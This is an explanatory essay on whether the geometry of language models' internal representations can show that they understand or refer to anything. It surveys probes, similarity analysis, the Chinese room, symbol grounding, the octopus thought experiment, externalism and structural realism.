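# Can the geometry of a language model's representations show that it understands or means anything?

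## Vectors, structure and what is being claimed

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and outputs a probability for each piece of text that could come next. In between, it works only with lists of numbers. Researchers can read these lists out of a running model, and the relations between them often mirror relations in the world. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the lists for the twelve months lie on a circle, that those for historical years lie along a curve, and that a simple formula recovers the latitude and longitude of cities. Some philosophers and AI researchers take such findings to show that the model's internal states are about months and cities, or even that the model understands something about them. Sceptics reply that a text-only model, whose inputs, outputs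 and training data are all text, has access only to patterns of words, and that its numbers mirror the world only because the words do.

### From text to vectors

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. GPT-4, for example, cuts "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). The model looks up a list of numbers for each token, adds information about the token's position, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called self-attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's list, giving more weight to more relevant tokens, and a small network then transforms the result. After the last layer, the model turns the last token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

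An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer produces for an input. A layer with n units produces n numbers, so we can treat the vector as a point in n-dimensional space, and in current models n runs into the thousands. Older word-vector systems gave "bank" the same vector in every context, whereas a language model produces one vector for "bank" in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about loans. A model therefore has no single vector for Warsaw, and a researcher has to pick a prompt, a layer and a token position. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that claims about how a model represents something have no definite meaning until the researcher specifies the model, the location in it, the feature and the test data.

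The parameters that govern all these operations start out random, and training sets them. In the main phase, called pre-training, developers feed the model sequences from a huge body of text and at each position compare its probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. With natural logarithms, a p of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a p of 0.01 gives 4.6. The penalty depends on how well the model predicts the text, not on whether the text is true. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average penalty over a large batch of tokens, and repeats this with fresh batches many thousands of times.

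Most chatbots go through further training on human preferences. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank different answers to the same prompt, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and its scores are used to adjust the language model. The raters may judge answers on helpfulness, harmlessness or accuracy, so the training includes a standard other than likelihood.

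The two kinds of training can favor different answers. The philosopher Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears of it. "Warsaw" is still the most likely way to finish "the capital city of Poland is", so it succeeds as a next-token prediction but fails as an answer to a factual question. Preference training rewards truth only as far as the raters know it or look it up, so a rater who had missed the news and didn't check would not mark "Warsaw" down.

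### Distance, angle and direction

Suppose a model used two numbers per word and gave Poland the vector (3, 4), Warsaw (4, 3) and France (0, 5). The arithmetic is the same in thousands of dimensions.

Distance is the length of the straight line between two points. Poland and Warsaw are √2, or about 1.4, apart, Poland and France about 3.2, and Warsaw and France about 4.5. Researchers usually report the angle between two vectors as its cosine, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. All three vectors here have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 for Poland and Warsaw, which is a narrow angle, and 15/25 = 0.6 for Warsaw and France. Two vectors can be close in angle but far apart in distance. Doubling Poland's vector to (6, 8), for example, moves the point 5 units away but leaves every angle the same. Subtracting Poland's vector from Warsaw's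 gives the direction from Poland to Warsaw, (1, −1). Adding the same step to France gives (1, 4), which is where one would look for Paris if "capital of" were a constant direction in the space.

Real models do show something like this. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". This regularity is less consistent than its fame suggests. Lee and colleagues point out that GloVe, a word-vector system from 2014, got 75% on one set of such analogies but under 30% on a larger set. Some structure also takes the form of a shape rather than a direction, such as the circle that days of the week form in some models. "Geometry" here therefore covers the distances, angles, directions and shapes that a model's activation vectors form.

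### Matching a structure to the world

To say that geometry "mirrors" the world is to assert a structural correspondence, and philosophers have an exact definition of it. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, takes his from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Take a set of internal states with a relation R among them, and a set of outside things with a relation S among those. The two correspond if there is a function f that maps the states onto the things such that, for every pair of states a and b,

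R(a, b) if and only if S(f(a), f(b)).

Suppose the things are Warsaw, Kraków and Paris, and S is the relation "lies within 500 km of". S holds between Warsaw and Kraków, but not between either of them and Paris. Suppose the states are a model's vectors for the three names, and R is the relation "lies within distance 2 of". There is a structural correspondence if the Warsaw and Kraków vectors lie within 2 of each other and both lie further than 2 from the Paris vector. R relates points in an abstract space and S relates places on the ground, but the correspondence only requires them to hold in the same pattern. Several states may map to one thing. If the model produces one vector for Warsaw in a sentence about its history and another in a sentence about its airport, both map to Warsaw. Since Warsaw lies within 500 km of itself, these two vectors must also lie within 2 of each other.

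One stray pair breaks an exact correspondence, and measured data always contain stray pairs. Researchers therefore find partial matches, in which the relation carries over for most pairs, or vector distances tend to grow with real distances without tracking them precisely. Williams describes a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues in which the similarities among three models' vectors for colour words matched those among the colours themselves to a modest but statistically significant degree. Because partial matches come in degrees, researchers have to decide how much agreement counts and work out how much would occur by chance. A rough match on a relation chosen in advance, such as plain distance, can still tell us more than an exact match on a relation chosen after seeing the data, because anyone free to tailor R to the data can produce an exact match between almost any two collections.

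One of the two main measuring tools is the linear probe, a simple linear predictor that researchers train to read a property off activation vectors. For a number such as latitude, it computes ŷ = w·(h − m) + b, where h is the activation vector, m is the average vector, and researchers fit w and b on some cities and test them on others. A probe with thousands of weights may score well by memorising which word goes with which answer. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use a standard check for this. They train a second probe on the same inputs with randomly assigned labels and subtract its score from the first. A low score can also mislead, because it may depend on how researchers define the property. When they probed a model trained on records of the board game Othello for whether a square held a black or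 a white piece, accuracy was only 62–75%. It rose to 99% when they probed instead for whether the piece was "mine" or "yours", from the viewpoint of the player to move. Some properties also don't fit on a straight line. Longitude is a loop, as *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) points out, so a linear probe has to treat 179° east and 179° west as opposite extremes although they are neighbours.

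Representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience, needs no trained predictor. To apply it to twelve cities, a researcher tabulates the distance between the model's vectors for each of the 66 pairs, makes a second table of the distances in an atlas, and correlates the two. The neuroscience article *Representational geometry* stresses the advantage that nobody has to work out which unit in one system matches which unit in the other, so the method can also compare a model with a brain region or with people's similarity judgements. It does lose some information, since a map of Europe flipped left to right yields exactly the same table as the correct one. It can also miss what a probe would find, because a probe can ignore most dimensions, while raw distances mix in everything else the vectors carry about a city, such as its size or its language.

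### Aboutness

Neither tool involves meaning, which philosophers describe with a separate vocabulary. The content of a representation is what it conveys about its subject, which can be accurate or inaccurate. For example, a map that puts Kraków north of Warsaw is wrong about where the cities are, while smoke drifting north from Kraków isn't wrong about anything. Reference is the narrower relation between a word or internal state and the particular thing or property it picks out, as "Kraków" picks out a city. The faulty map and a correct one refer to the same two cities but differ in content.

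In philosophy, intentionality means being about something, and it has no special connection to intending to act. It is original if a state has it by itself and derived if it comes from an interpreter. On the usual view, a thought about Kraków has original intentionality, while ink on a map has derived intentionality, which comes from the people who make and read maps. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) draw a closely related line between intrinsic and extrinsic meaning, but they place it differently. They count the sentences people utter as intrinsically meaningful, because the speakers' own meaningful states produce them, and they reserve "extrinsic" for cases like letters that ants happen to trace in sand.

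Few dispute that language models' outputs have at least derived intentionality, since users read them and find them meaningful. The open question is whether anything in the model has original intentionality, which does not depend on an interpreter. This is a version of the symbol-grounding problem of how symbols get meaning from anything besides other symbols. A researcher who finds a direction in activation space and labels it "latitude" has interpreted the direction, but has not yet shown that it has original intentionality.

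### Four claims about a model and its cities

Arguments about geometry and understanding often conflate claims that need quite different support. For example, a model's activation vectors for city names might contain the cities' coordinates.

One structural claim is that the vectors mirror the layout of the cities. Probes and similarity tables test this directly, and for places the result is positive. Lee and colleagues list a 2024 study in which Gurnee and Tegmark recovered latitude and longitude from the Llama 2 and Pythia families of language models.

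A stronger claim, about use, is that the model relies on this structure when it produces its answers. No probe score can establish this because, as Wang and colleagues warn, the model need not rely on a feature that a probe can read from its vectors. Testing the claim requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the model's internal state. For example, a researcher could shift Kraków's vector north along the latitude direction, ask the model which city is further north, and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model isn't using that direction, at least for that question.

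Even if it does flip, it doesn't follow that the vectors are about cities. Williams raises the possibility that in such cases the model is exploiting a match between its vectors and the statistics of words, and that the vectors match the world only because those statistics do. The vectors would then be about how people use the names "Kraków" and "Warsaw". For them to be about the cities, the model must use their correspondence with the places themselves, and that correspondence must help explain the model's success at some task.

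The claim that a model understands goes further still. A car's navigation unit stores coordinates and plans routes with them, but few people would conclude that it understands what a city is. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models' states refer to the world, but they explicitly decline to say that the models understand anything, and they think such states are unlikely to be enough for understanding on their own.

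A system need not meet these conditions in order. A model could in principle store Kraków's position in a format with no map-like geometry, and its states might still be about Kraków. Failing to find that geometry would count against only one of the ways a model's states could have content.

### Evidence for understanding, or what understanding consists in

Someone who appeals to the geometry of a model's representations may be making either of two claims. The first is that the geometry is evidence of understanding, as a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever. The second is that the geometry is at least part of what understanding consists in, as a high body temperature is part of what a fever consists in. Different objections apply to each claim.

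The geometry of a model's representations is evidence of understanding only to the extent that it is more likely in a model that understands than in one that doesn't. Karkada and colleagues found the same kinds of structure, including circles and recoverable coordinates, in shallow word-vector systems that learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. Their explanation is that words for nearby times or places tend to appear together, and that this regularity is enough to produce the geometry. Hardly anyone thinks those older systems understand geography. If they don't, the geometry can occur without understanding, and finding it in a larger model is weak evidence on its own. Structure that word-pair counts couldn't produce would be stronger evidence.

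The same systems raise a different difficulty for the claim that understanding or content consists in the geometry. If having the structure were sufficient, these systems would understand some geography too. A defender of the claim can accept that or add a condition. Williams reports that theorists of structural correspondence rarely treat it as sufficient even for representation, and broadly agree that the system must also use the correspondence in a way that explains success at a task.

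Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained model whose random starting parameters happen to equal those of a fully trained one. The two models would have identical activation vectors, with the same distances and angles between them. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the untrained model's states would still refer to nothing, because no history of learning had given them the function of carrying information about the world. A critic may find this hard to accept, since the two models behave identically. But if Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, geometry could be a reliable sign of content in every model anyone actually builds without being what gives the states their content.

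## Thought experiments about meaning from text alone

The best-known arguments against meaning in language models start from what the system has to work with, either symbols and rules for handling them or, in the most recent version, only text. They don't depend on what anyone finds inside the model, so if one succeeds, it holds whatever shape the activation vectors take.

### The Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one such story, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. A program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't include this detail. Some AI researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story.

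The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined doing a computer program's job by hand. He knows no Chinese, and someone locks him in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes, and the rules tell him which ones to pass out in response to which others. He doesn't know that the batches are a story, some background knowledge about such stories and a set of questions, or that the symbols he passes out are answers. He gets so good at following the rules that nobody outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

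Searle argues that a person could carry out the steps of any program without understanding the language it deals with. If running the program were enough for understanding, that person would understand the language, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough by itself. He explains that a program processes symbols only by their shapes, and a shape doesn't settle what a symbol is about, so a computer has "only a syntax but no semantics". He accepted that machines can think, because he counted brains as machines, but he believed that understanding comes from brains' biological causal powers and not from any program they run.

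If the program in Searle's Chinese room were a language model, the man inside would multiply and add numbers instead of matching characters. He would write activation vectors on scratch paper, and the vectors for city names might form a rough map of China without his noticing. So if Searle is right that running a program isn't sufficient for understanding, this kind of geometry isn't sufficient either.

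According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and since he wouldn't understand Chinese, neither would it. This inference isn't valid in general, because a part of a man can have a property that he lacks, as when his brain weighs 1.4 kg and he weighs more. One version of the reply holds that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle objected that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another, but this assumes that the Chinese subsystem doesn't understand, which is the point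 in dispute.

Searle's argument is stronger when he asks why anyone should believe in the second subsystem. If the only reason is that it runs a program and produces the right answers, he says, then his stomach may understand things too, since it can also be described as taking in information and running a program. The systems reply could still be right, but it needs evidence beyond the answers, and the obvious place to look is the system's internal workings.

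In the robot reply, the computer sits in a robot with a television camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causal connections to the things around it. Searle first responds that this concedes his main claim, that handling symbols isn't enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. The camera's signals reach him as more Chinese characters, and the characters he passes out drive the motors, but he knows neither fact and understands no more than before. This has some force as an argument about understanding but is weaker as an argument about reference. Theories that make reference depend on causal links to the world don't require anyone inside the system to be aware of those links.

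### A dictionary with no way out

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, gave the difficulty its usual name and a simpler illustration. Suppose you want to learn Chinese, and your only source is a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Whatever you look up, you find only more symbols. If you already speak another language, this is very hard, but codebreakers have done something similar with ancient scripts by drawing on a first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks you couldn't learn Chinese this way as your first language, and that a computer with only symbols is in the same position.

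He assumes that symbols are arbitrary, so a word's shape gives no hint of what it stands for, and that the dictionary relates symbols only to each other. He also assumes that relations among meaningless symbols, however many there are, can't give any of them a meaning. People who think that geometry can ground meaning have to deny this last assumption. They can take some encouragement from the codebreakers, whose success depends on the pattern of the text containing a great deal of information, although the first-language learner has nothing to match that pattern against.

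Harnad's solution was to tie the most basic symbols to the senses. In his account, a person who looks at a horse forms an iconic representation, an inner copy of the shape that the horse casts on the retina. These copies let the person tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are. To recognise something as a horse, the person needs a categorical representation, a learned detector for the features that separate horses from mules, donkeys and other things they might be confused with. The word "horse" names whatever sets off the detector. Someone who has detectors for horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description, so only some words need a direct tie to the senses. Harnad expected neural networks to be good at learning the detectors. He didn't count the networks themselves as symbol systems, so his problem, as he stated it, doesn't strictly apply to a language model.

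### The octopus and the coconut catapult

Searle and Harnad both allow that a system without understanding might give faultless answers. But Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argued that a system trained on text alone would eventually make mistakes that showed it didn't understand.

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. This relation is a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use e to convey. Understanding e is working out i. When someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns an actual window. A text-only model is trained on a vast number of expressions but never on the intents that go with them. They conclude that it has no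 signal from which to learn M, and that more text wouldn't help.

In Bender and Koller's story, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will respond to almost anything A sends. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks how to improve it. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it sends a reply that B often gave to similar messages, "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, a bear attacks A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller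 say the octopus would fail at this point.

They supported this with examples from GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They asked it for advice about the bear five times, and got suggestions such as punching the bear with one of the sticks. They also gave it the words "Three plus five equals" five times, and it never continued with "eight". They expected any model trained purely on text to fail at this sum.

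That prediction was wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that current language models often give plausible answers when asked how to build a coconut catapult, and by 2022 some were solving complex quantitative reasoning problems. Bender and Koller could reply that today's chatbots also learn from human ratings, and so from more than form. But ratings can't explain the arithmetic, which models learned from predicting text. Bender and Koller also can't excuse the failed prediction by pointing to the amount of text, since they had said explicitly that the amount didn't matter.

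Bender and Koller seem to have been wrong about what prediction requires. They reasoned that because people keep saying new things, an octopus without meanings would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. Søgaard (2025), however, argues in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that because language models are too small to store most of their training text, they must find some other way to predict it well, and he thinks this takes semantics. Form and meaning also turned out to be harder to separate than Bender and Koller's argument required. They consider a model that is trained on Java code but never shown a program running. They concede that public code contains unit tests, which record what a program should return for a given input, and that these could partly ground the language, though only for a learner whose developers had equipped it to interpret them. Ordinary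 prose is full of similar material, such as worked sums and reports of what happened when someone tried something, and language models learned from it even though nobody had equipped them to recognise it.

Even if the prediction is set aside, the octopus still can't pick a coconut out of a pile of objects. That is a real gap, but it may not show that its word "coconut" means nothing. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, and we don't conclude that "elm" is meaningless when they say it. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story so that the castaways never notice the switch. However well the octopus performs, it can still seem that its messages mean nothing in themselves. But this version of the story is a variant of Searle's Chinese room. The original was an advance on Searle because experiments could test it, and this version loses that advantage.

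### From symbols to vectors

Unlike the words in Harnad's dictionary, the vectors in a language model aren't arbitrary. Training places words that occur in similar contexts near each other, so a vector's position carries information about how people use the word. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this doesn't yet solve Harnad's problem. The model relates numbers only to other numbers, as the dictionary relates words only to other words, and it remains unclear how any of the numbers could be about a thing in the world without an interpreter. They call this the vector grounding problem.

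Part of the confusion, they think, comes from the word "grounding", which researchers use for five different connections:

- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it picks out, as both the word "Paris" and a map of Paris connect to the city.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to perceptions and movements, such as "football" to the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick.
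- Relational grounding connects a word to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried" and "male".
- Communicative grounding is the work that two speakers do to make sure they understand each other, for example by asking for clarification.
- Epistemic grounding connects words to a store of information. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, searched a database of rules and facts when a doctor entered a patient's symptoms.

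They think only referential grounding addresses the problem, because the other four kinds connect a representation to further representations. A database entry must already have a meaning before a link to it can give a word meaning, and the same is true of whatever two speakers agree on. They allow one exception. The meaning of "and" plausibly consists in the inferences it permits, such as the step from "A and B" to "A", so a model that learned those inferences would have the word's whole meaning. But few words are like "and", which doesn't stand for anything in the world.

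The same reasoning counts against Harnad's solution. Linking "horse" to an inner image of a horse connects two representations, but leaves open what makes the image an image of horses. If the image represents horses because it resembles them, the theory needs to explain how resemblance provides grounding. Harnad could answer that horses cause the image through light falling on the retina. That would connect the image to the world, but the connection would be causal, and nothing in the argument restricts causal links to the senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding, and that a text-only model could achieve it if training gave some of its states the function of tracking things in the world.

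### Meaning as conceptual role

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that most words need a connection to the world to have meaning. Piantadosi and Hill reject that assumption in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). "Justice" has meaning although there is no object one could point to, and so does "perpetual motion machine", although no such machine could exist. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once used them without knowing that they named the same thing, so there must be more to their meaning than the planet. Even "postage stamp" doesn't get its meaning from the stamps we have seen, since we would recognise a stamp that was made of glass, was bigger than a house, or consisted of pheromones that intelligent ants put on their letters. All of these share the role of being bought and attached to a letter to get it delivered.

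On this theory, known as conceptual-role semantics, a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. Most people can't say what force or mass ultimately is, but they know that force equals mass times acceleration, and this relation is part of what each term means to them. Piantadosi and Hill infer that we have to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other to find out whether it has meanings, because its training data, architecture and objective can't settle the question. They cite the geometry of these states as evidence, including the match between models' colour vectors and human colour space. If they are right, this geometry may even be part of what meaning is, provided it captures the relations that make up a conceptual role.

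They also explain how a learner could pick up such roles from text alone. Astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. Human concepts produced the text, so a learner might likewise work back from text to concepts. A mathematical result makes this more plausible. For some physical systems that vary in many dimensions, researchers can reconstruct the whole system's geometry from measurements of a single quantity over time. This undermines the intuition that a signal as limited as text couldn't preserve enough information about thought, though it doesn't prove that text does.

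The theory has difficulty explaining reference. Piantadosi and Hill write that having the right relations between concepts allows one to determine what a word refers to. The philosopher Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment is a well-known counterexample. He imagined a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is another substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on both planets would have thought the same things about "water" and drawn the same inferences. The word would have had the same conceptual role on both planets, but it would have referred to H₂O on ours and XYZ on the other. Piantadosi and Hill can accommodate this by treating reference as one optional part of a word's role, as they do elsewhere in the same paper. On that view, a model could have a good deal of meaning, but it would still be an open question whether its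 word "water" refers to anything.

It is also unclear which geometric relations count toward meaning. "Hot" and "cold" can have neighbouring vectors because they appear in similar sentences, but in reasoning each excludes the other, and closeness alone doesn't capture that. A conceptual-role theorist therefore needs evidence about how the model uses its vectors in inference, as well as where they lie. Piantadosi and Hill would probably accept that even simple word-vector systems have a little meaning, because they think meaning comes in degrees. The concept of water, for example, already had some meaning before people discovered that water is H₂O.

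### Reference inherited from other speakers

Twin Earth is part of the case for externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen use externalism to defend language models. They compare a student called Luke with some ants. Luke has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly states that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. (Kurt Gödel proved this.) Luke texts the sentence to a friend, and the ants happen to trace the same letters in the sand.

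Luke's message is a false claim about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though he has never met the man and the only substantial thing he believes about him is true of Gödel instead. The ants' letters refer to nobody. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that Luke's case is different because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back, speaker by speaker, to Peano. They also borrow the elm and beech example from Putnam, who held that most of us refer to elms by deferring to people who can recognise one.

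This is a reply to the claim that form can't yield reference. Each "Peano" in a language model's training data has a history that leads back to the man, so the data is more than bare form. The model has no access to that history, but neither does Luke. Mandelkern and Linzen add the case of Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with a text screen as his only contact with other people. If he learned to chat normally and typed a sentence about Peano, most of us would take him to be referring to Peano. But that may be partly because Izzy is human. He also has a mind as well as belonging to the community, so the example doesn't show whether belonging is enough for reference.

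The answer now depends on whether a model belongs to the speech community, which Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled. One obstacle is intention. The philosopher Saul Kripke required anyone who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from, as Cappelen and Dever recall in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the requirement can't be demanding, because small children refer to things without having any thoughts about reference or communities. They say it is an open question whether a model can meet even the undemanding version. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, avoid the issue by comparing a model's output to a copy. A copied word can keep its reference without anyone intending anything, as long as the right causal chain connects it to the original.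 They accept that this holds even for a program that just looks up which word followed the previous thousand words in its data, and so mostly reproduces existing text.

That example shows that inherited reference establishes little, because if a copying program's words refer, then reference requires no particular internal structure. Cappelen and Dever say explicitly that "Paris" is about Paris because of the history of the name, not because of how a network computes with it. The name would refer to Paris whether the model contained a perfect map of France or no map at all. Søgaard considers this too permissive. A badly trained model that had learned only that capital letters follow full stops would have the same causal link to the text as a good one, and nobody would say that it understands language. This is a fair objection to the claim that the link is sufficient for understanding, but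 Mandelkern and Linzen don't make that claim. They ask only whether the words refer, and set aside whether the model itself refers to anything by using them.

In 2024, Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy published what they called an internalist rejoinder to Mandelkern and Linzen. According to Søgaard, they argue against externalism as a general explanation of reference, though they seem to accept it for certain parts of speech. Proper names suit externalism best, since "Peano" refers to one person and the history of the name can lead back to him. It is much less obvious what the history of "justice" or "although" would lead back to. If externalism only works for some kinds of words, Luke's example still stands, but it can't be generalised to everything a model writes. Baggio and Murphy conclude that language models grasp relations among words but don't have reference in general.

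### Getting round the problem

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, accept that the text comes from people who had already connected their words to the world, and draw a negative conclusion from it. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes systems by the arrows between their parts, to compare two routes from a question to a claim about the world. A person consults sources and interprets them, and also has an arrow leading straight to the world, which stands for experience. On the other route a prompt goes into a trained model, text comes out, and the user interprets it. The model has no arrow to the world. Its answer to a question h counts as sound if

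P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that every proposition a reader takes from it is among those that a well-informed person could have drawn from reliable sources. When models succeed by this standard, Floridi and colleagues argue, it is because human authors have already done the grounding. The models therefore circumvent the problem and don't solve it.

They apply this to each of the other replies. Human concepts, they argue, get their roles partly from bodily experience and social norms, so a model that copies the pattern of roles hasn't acquired the experience or norms that help produce it. If some of a model's states do track features of the world, as Coelho Mollo and Millière believe, that tracking derives from the people who wrote the text. Adding images doesn't help, because a digital photograph is also a representation made by people.

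The mathematics doesn't establish any of this, because Floridi and colleagues chose to draw the diagram without an arrow from the model to the world and to have the user interpret the output. The argument has to come from the accompanying prose, which uses "parasitic" to mean both that a model's states originate with human writers and that they depend on human interpreters for what they are about now. The first is plainly true, but the second doesn't follow from it. A child who learns about Paris from a teacher doesn't afterwards need an interpreter for her concept to be about Paris. Floridi and colleagues themselves allow that someone can learn about Paris from Wikipedia, by taking part in a community whose members have the right connections to the city. They exclude models from such communities on the grounds that models have no experiences and can't answer for what they assert. These may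 be good reasons to deny that a model understands or makes claims, but Mandelkern and Linzen dispute whether reference requires either experience or accountability. The point about photographs is weaker still, since a person looking at a horse also sees it by way of an image, the one on the retina.

### The standard positions

Søgaard sorts the debate into five positions. He distinguishes inferential semantics, which is about how expressions relate to each other, from referential semantics, which is about how expressions relate to things.

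| Position | What models have | Grounds for it | Some defenders on his list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No semantics | Training concerns only form | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| 2 | Inferential semantics only | Text shows how words relate to each other, not to things | Piantadosi and Hill; Baggio and Murphy |
| 3 | Both kinds | Internal structure matches the structure of the world | Søgaard's earlier work; Pavlick |
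| 4 | Both kinds | Words inherit reference through chains of use | Cappelen and Dever; Mandelkern and Linzen; Lederman and Mahowald |
| 5 | Inferential semantics, plus reference in chatbots only | Human feedback connects chatbots to the world | Butlin; Coelho Mollo and Millière |

Some of these people fit only loosely in their rows. Søgaard describes the debate as being about "semantic understanding", but several of the people he lists defend claims about reference and take no position on understanding. He also classifies Coelho Mollo and Millière based on an early version of their paper. The revised version argues that pre-training without human feedback can be enough in limited domains, so it no longer belongs in the last row.

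Søgaard doubts that anyone holds the first position. Models draw correct inferences about text they have never seen, which memorised word sequences can't explain, so he suspects that its defenders mean to deny only reference. He argues against the view that only chatbots refer by imagining a model so good that the feedback stage changes none of its parameters. The versions before and after that stage would be identical, but on this view only the later one and its copies would refer. He finds this absurd, but an externalist need not, because Twin Earth already commits externalists to saying that two speakers with the same thoughts and inferences can refer to different things because their histories differ.

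Søgaard favours a sixth position, which combines internal structure with chains of use. He suggests that names get their reference mostly from the chains, and colour words mostly from structure. Like the third position, this one allows geometry to help fix what a word refers to. But he takes the evidence to show only that researchers can map a model's vectors onto other representations, such as those of an image-recognition system. He calls this weak referential semantics, to distinguish it from a connection to the world itself. By Coelho Mollo and Millière's standard, the mapping isn't referential grounding, because it links one set of representations to another.

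## Structural realism and Newman's objection

A defender of language models can answer Coelho Mollo and Millière by appealing to structural realism, a long-standing view in the philosophy of science that even our best physics gives us knowledge only of the world's structure. If physicists know nothing beyond structure, it seems unfair to require more of a model.

### Structure as all we know, or as all there is

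A scientific theory can predict well and still be wrong about what exists. In the nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel explained light as waves in an elastic solid called the ether, which physicists later replaced with James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) sets out the resulting dilemma. The success of science would be a miracle if its theories weren't at least roughly true, but so many successful theories have been abandoned that today's may well be too. In 1989 the philosopher John Worrall tried to accept both points. He argued that the mathematical form of Fresnel's theory carried over into Maxwell's, so we should believe a successful theory's account of how things are related and stay agnostic about what the things are. Similarly, chemists once explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston,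 which doesn't exist. But they already classed burning, breathing and the calcination of metals as one kind of process, with the smelting of ore as its reverse, and the oxygen theory kept that pattern.

Bertrand Russell had reached a similar view six decades earlier, in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). He assumed that we have direct access only to our own percepts, such as the sound of a note or the look of a page, and have to infer everything else. If two notes sound different, he reasoned, something different must have reached the ear. The notes we hear run from low to high, so their causes must also form a series, ordered by some property that varies with pitch. We can know the order of the series, but not what the property is like in itself. Russell thought that perception gives us knowledge only because structure is preserved between the object and the observer. Light from a printed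 page keeps the arrangement of the letters, for example, and we can't read the page from too far away because that arrangement is lost. He concluded that we can validly infer only structure from our percepts, and he described structure as "what can be expressed by mathematical logic".

Russell and Worrall are epistemic structural realists, who think that things have a nature beyond their structure but that we can't know it. Ontic structural realists, such as James Ladyman and Steven French, think the world fundamentally consists of structure. They draw on quantum mechanics, which can describe two electrons as having opposite spins without giving either one a definite spin or any other feature that would tell them apart. Some conclude that there are no individual objects. Others accept that there are objects but deny that they have any features beyond their relations. Critics object that relations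 can't exist without things to relate.

### The argument carried over to language models

Applied to a language model, the argument is that anyone can know only the structure of the world, and the model's vectors have that structure, so the model is missing nothing that anyone could know.

The second premise needs a reason to expect that vectors trained on text would match the world. Søgaard gave one in earlier work, which Ramidi and Scharp (2026) quote in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*. He argued that words people use together tend to name things that occur together in our experience. Someone describing a hike is likely to mention a mountain, a trail and camping, so the vectors for those words end up close together, as the things themselves do in our mental picture of the world. Ramidi and Scharp add that patterns among things cause patterns in human experience, which cause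 patterns in text. They suggest that grounding may require only the right patterns, caused in the right way.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion needs a further step, because something can have a structure without knowing it. A road atlas, for example, has much of the structure of a country but doesn't know anything about the country. At best, the argument could remove one reason for denying that a model knows things, which is that it has only structure to go on.

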